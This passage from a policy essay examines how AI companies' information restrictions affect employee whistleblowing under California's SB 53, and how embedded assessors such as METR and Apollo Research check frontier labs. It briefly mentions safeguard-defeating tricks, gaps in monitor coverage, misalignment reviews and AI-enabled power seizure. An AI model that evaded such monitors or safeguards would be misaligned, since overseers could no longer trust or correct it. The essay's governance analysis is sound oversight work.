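| Removes one employee's access because she gave a protected warning | Retaliation, if the loss is serious enough |
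| Removes her access because it expects her to report a violation | Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation for expected reports |
| Removes her access because it expects a warning about a lawful danger | Uncertain, because SB 53's own section mentions only disclosures already made |
| Restricts a whole team after one member warns | The person who warned may have a claim; her colleagues' claims are weaker |
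| Adopts a need-to-know rule for ordinary security reasons | Probably lawful |

These differences could push a cautious company towards broader restrictions. Suppose 50 people can read a test report and one of them has warned the attorney general. If the company removes only her access, 49 colleagues can still read the report, but it risks a retaliation claim. If it cites security and limits the report to ten people, it has a better defence, but 40 people who might have raised a warning lose access instead of one. The company would also lose whatever those 40 people contributed, which may outweigh the legal advantage. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to some co-workers and to people the employer suspects of being whistleblowers. This would help colleagues in some of these cases but would not make a general access rule unlawful.

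### The first official figures

There are no official figures yet on how often employees use SB 53's protections. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, still treats the law as just beginning to be implemented. Starting on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about covered employees' reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents.

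The attorney general's report need not include warnings from other employees, such as an engineer who uses section 1102.5 to report a false public statement. It will also leave out any details that could identify a covered employee, which may seriously limit the report when only a few companies are involved. If the first report showed just three warnings, there might have been few serious dangers, or few people who knew about them. Knowing how many covered employees each company has, and how many can read its test results, would help distinguish these explanations, but SB 53 does not require companies to publish either number.

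The EU's protection for reports of AI Act breaches is four months old, and the AI Office does not appear to have published a count of the reports received. Under the whistleblower directive, member states are to send the European Commission yearly statistics if they collect them centrally. Those statistics cover many areas of EU law, so they may not show how many reports concerned AI.

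## Ways to keep warnings useful when access is restricted

A company can restrict information for good reasons and still leave its employees able to warn a regulator. It can tell employees about a danger while withholding the technical secrets behind it. Regulators can ask employees to check the company's statements, and outside organisations can piece together what several employees know. Independent assessors can work inside the company, so that less depends on staff coming forward.

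### Separating security secrets from risk findings

To warn a regulator, an employee needs to know what the model did in a test, how often its safeguards fail, what managers decided and what the company told the public. A company could therefore send its risk findings to everyone who works on the model while restricting access to the weights, training code and methods that a thief could use to copy it. The table shows one way to divide the information.

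| Information | Use to a thief, rival or attacker | Use in a warning | What most staff could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high | Almost none | Nothing |
| Training methods | High | Low, unless the method causes the danger | A description of the danger |
| A model's advice on a biological weapon | High | High | That the model gave expert-level help |
| A trick that defeats a safeguard | High until the company fixes it | High | How often the safeguard fails |
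| Minutes of a meeting about a release | Low | High | The decision and any objections |
| How AI speeds up the company's research | High | High | A rough estimate of the speed |

For the biological weapon and the safeguard, the company can separate the conclusion from the dangerous details. This is harder for research speed, because the best evidence of the danger may also be what rivals most want to know. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

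A conclusion shared without its supporting evidence can still prompt an investigation. METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before led the chair of a House of Commons committee to ask the company why it had redacted the report. In the company's reply of 4 December, White (2026), who heads its UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the missing information and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. If an employee passed on only a conclusion, a regulator would need the power to demand the supporting evidence.

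Employees could also receive more detail than the public does. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving employees, under nondisclosure agreements, lightly redacted reports on whether the company is following its safety framework. Those agreements would need an exception for reports to regulators, since SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures.

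Suppose 50 people can read a full test report, and each has a 0.2% chance of warning a regulator. The chance of at least one warning is about 10%. If another 450 people receive an honest summary, and each is half as likely to warn because the evidence is thinner, the chance rises to 42%. If all 500 had the full report, it would be 63%, so the summary makes up much of the difference.

Forethought, a research organisation, worries that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It therefore recommends that AI projects share information more widely about what their models can do, which rules the models are meant to follow and how the projects use their computing power. Information about computing power could help an employee notice a large training run that the company had not declared. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists such information as too commercially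 sensitive to publish. Sharing it with staff, or with a few outsiders under strict confidentiality, might be an acceptable compromise.

The obvious weakness is that the company writes the summary. If managers leave out a failed test, the 450 readers may feel reassured and stop asking questions, which could be worse than telling them nothing. One protection would be a record of every deletion and the reason for it, open to the board and the regulator. Managers could still call an embarrassing result a security secret, but they would have to write that reason in the record.

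### Letting employees check what the company declares

Employees with limited information can still recognise a false statement about their own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides an overseer's task into checking a party's declarations and looking for undeclared activities. Whistleblower programmes could help with both. The paper describes narrow programmes, kept from the public, that would let employees report violations without exposing models, data or code.

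The paper is about governments that want to check on one another, but a regulator could use the same idea with a company. A simple procedure might have five steps:

1. The company gives the regulator a declaration of which models it has trained, how it tested them, what it found and which safeguards are in use.
2. The regulator breaks the declaration into short statements, each of which members of one team could check.
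3. The regulator picks employees at random from each team and shows them only the statements about their own work. It does this away from the office, on equipment the company doesn't control.
4. Each employee marks every statement as true, false or impossible to judge. Everyone selected has to answer, so meeting the regulator does not mark anyone out as a whistleblower.
5. The regulator follows up on conflicting answers by questioning several teams at once, including some that reported no problem. This makes it harder for managers to work out who disagreed.

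In the earlier example of the missing filter, the sales engineers knew that some customers would get the model without it but did not know this was dangerous. If the declaration stated that every customer's requests pass through the filter, a sales engineer could mark it false without learning what the filter is for. Suppose the regulator asks 20 sales engineers and each has only a 10% chance of contradicting the company. The chance that at least one does is 88%, whereas nobody would have volunteered a warning.

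SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state of California assessments of the risks from models they use internally, so there are declarations for employees to check. But access to those files is restricted, so the state would need permission to show employees even the few sentences that concern them.

Checking only whether a statement is true can also miss that it is misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic produced in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested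 that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

An employee who had seen both versions might well have marked the public sentence as true. The regulator would learn more by also asking whether the statement omits anything that could change a reader's conclusion. The missing uncertainty mattered to how the company should act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

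Company declarations can also be too vague for employees to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. An employee can check that the company ran a particular test on the released version, but can't check that the model is safe, because researchers have no settled way to measure safety. A regulator would have to specify the form of the declaration before asking staff about it.

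The procedure also can't expose a project the company leaves out altogether, unless the regulator asks open questions as well, and it can fail if people lie. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but finds their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews are similarly limited because they depend on whether those people can lie undetected. Better lie detectors might help, but the paper warns that governments could abuse them.

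### Pooling partial accounts and consulting experts

Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, runs a "digital safe" where workers can deposit what they know. The safe can bring together partial accounts from several people, none of whom could have given a convincing warning alone. It can also reassure a hesitant employee that somebody else has noticed the same thing.

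Pooling works only if at least one person from each group that holds a necessary fact makes a deposit. In the filter example, suppose each of the 250 testers and 250 sales engineers has a 0.2% chance of making a deposit. The safe then has about a 16% chance of receiving both facts. If each person's chance is instead 0.5%, because depositing feels less risky than calling a regulator, the safe receives both facts about half the time.

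Even these figures may be too optimistic, because people deposit concerns when they are worried, and neither team in the example was. A pool works better when each employee already suspects something, such as a tester who finds the filter unreliable and a sales engineer who thinks a customer's contract looks odd. The declaration check avoids this limitation because the regulator chooses the questions.

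The law may not protect an employee who gives confidential information to a private pool, because SB 53's protection for external reports does not cover reports to a non-profit. A collection of secrets from several AI companies would also attract spies. A state attorney general could reduce the legal problem by running a pool, for example by searching reports submitted through a portal like New York's for accounts that fit together. However, employees who distrust the government might not report to a pool it runs.

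Other employees have the facts but don't know how serious they are. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them consult independent experts without revealing their company's secrets. A tester could ask how worrying it is when a filter lets through one in five requests of a certain kind, without naming the model or describing the requests. If an expert said this was dangerous, the answer could help the tester decide whether to go to a regulator, and might help show that she had reasonable cause.

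An expert can't supply facts that the company has hidden from the person asking. The tester in an earlier example saw ten safeguards fail but didn't know another team had fixed nine of them, and an expert who heard only her account would be just as misled. A question may also become too general to answer once the employee removes everything confidential. Consultation therefore helps most when the employee has seen the important evidence but lacks the training or confidence to judge it.

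### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers have often received a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. The attack on Hugging Face began this way. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't examine these by testing the model alone.

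Anthropic's arrangement with METR has become much more open. For an earlier review, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR staff have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. They work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

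In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

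The table compares the arrangements, using terms that the companies and assessors have published.

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to that of employees | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
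| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs | Results on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help monitor and correct training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

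Several of these assessors can tell the public when a restriction has affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These disclosures make it harder for a company to hide evidence unnoticed, but a regulator can't learn from them what the evidence was.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could become the most serious restriction. Transluce will study at least one such model and give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a danger, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce. If OpenAI kept more of its strongest models internal, as some employees have discussed, the ban would cover more of the models that matter most.

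Publication may also come late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that should have stopped a release, unless the company has to delay the release as well.

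Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI company staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company employees. But it took no payment from Anthropic for its research speed assessment, and its public statement about the redactions embarrassed the company. METR's lack of legal authority seems the more serious objection, because Anthropic could end its access, whereas a bank can't send its government examiners home.

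### Why assessors still need employees

Assessors could replace some employee warnings. They can read test results without waiting for anyone to volunteer them, and they have less to lose from a bad finding than an employee whose pay and equity depend on the company. But a few people can't read everything in a large company. METR's research speed assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

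Suppose an assessor interviews 15 of a company's 500 employees at random, and ten employees know about a hidden danger. The chance of interviewing at least one of the ten is about 26%. If the company restricts the information to five people, the chance falls to about 14%. Compartmentalization therefore weakens random interviews too, unless the assessor has some other clue. One employee who could safely say "talk to the people who tested the filter" would help the assessor more than dozens of random interviews.

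In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also says that interviews "help you find your blind spots." She thought only two of OpenAI's four assessors could talk to employees, and noted that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that they can ask to speak to more people.

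Apollo's terms make an unplanned tip difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee can't use this route to report a manager in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps office rumours from being published, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which employee accounts become public.

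Employees may hold back even in an approved interview. Homewood and colleagues, drawing mostly on research into audits in other industries, list several reasons:

- They fear retaliation from managers or colleagues.
- They doubt that speaking up will change anything.
- They want to protect their pay. In one study, groups became more dishonest when their members shared a reward, as employees with equity do when a successful release raises the company's value.
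- They worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or about creating evidence that the company knew of a harm and did nothing.

However, Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what a confidentiality agreement covers.

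Anonymity may conflict with security. The same paper suggests tracking which files reviewers open, to stop them from stealing secrets. But a manager who saw a reviewer open an obscure test report an hour after meeting an engineer could guess what the engineer had said. The company could reduce this risk by letting only a small security team read the tracking records and forbidding that team to use them to identify sources.

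The dispute at OpenAI shows how quickly employees' confidence can suffer. One of the three safety team members it dismissed in the autumn of 2026, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR's audit of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but with strict limits.

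Whatever the real reason, other employees now have to guess which conversations with an assessor are safe. SB 53 doesn't protect reports made to outside assessors. A company could promise in writing not to punish honest answers to assessors, and lawmakers could extend the law's protection to reports made to them. Either step would make a tip more likely without giving any employee access to more information.

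Assessors could also weaken the company's reason for hiding a danger from its own staff. In the earlier model, telling an eleventh employee added about $3 million to the expected loss when each informed person had a 5% chance of warning an outsider. If there is already a 60% chance that an assessor will find the danger and cost the company as much as a warning would, the eleventh employee adds only $1.2 million, because the assessor would often have exposed the danger anyway. Hiding the danger then protects the company much less, but the company still loses the benefits of sharing information. This works only if managers expect the assessor to see the evidence, report it to someone who can act, and still be in place next year.
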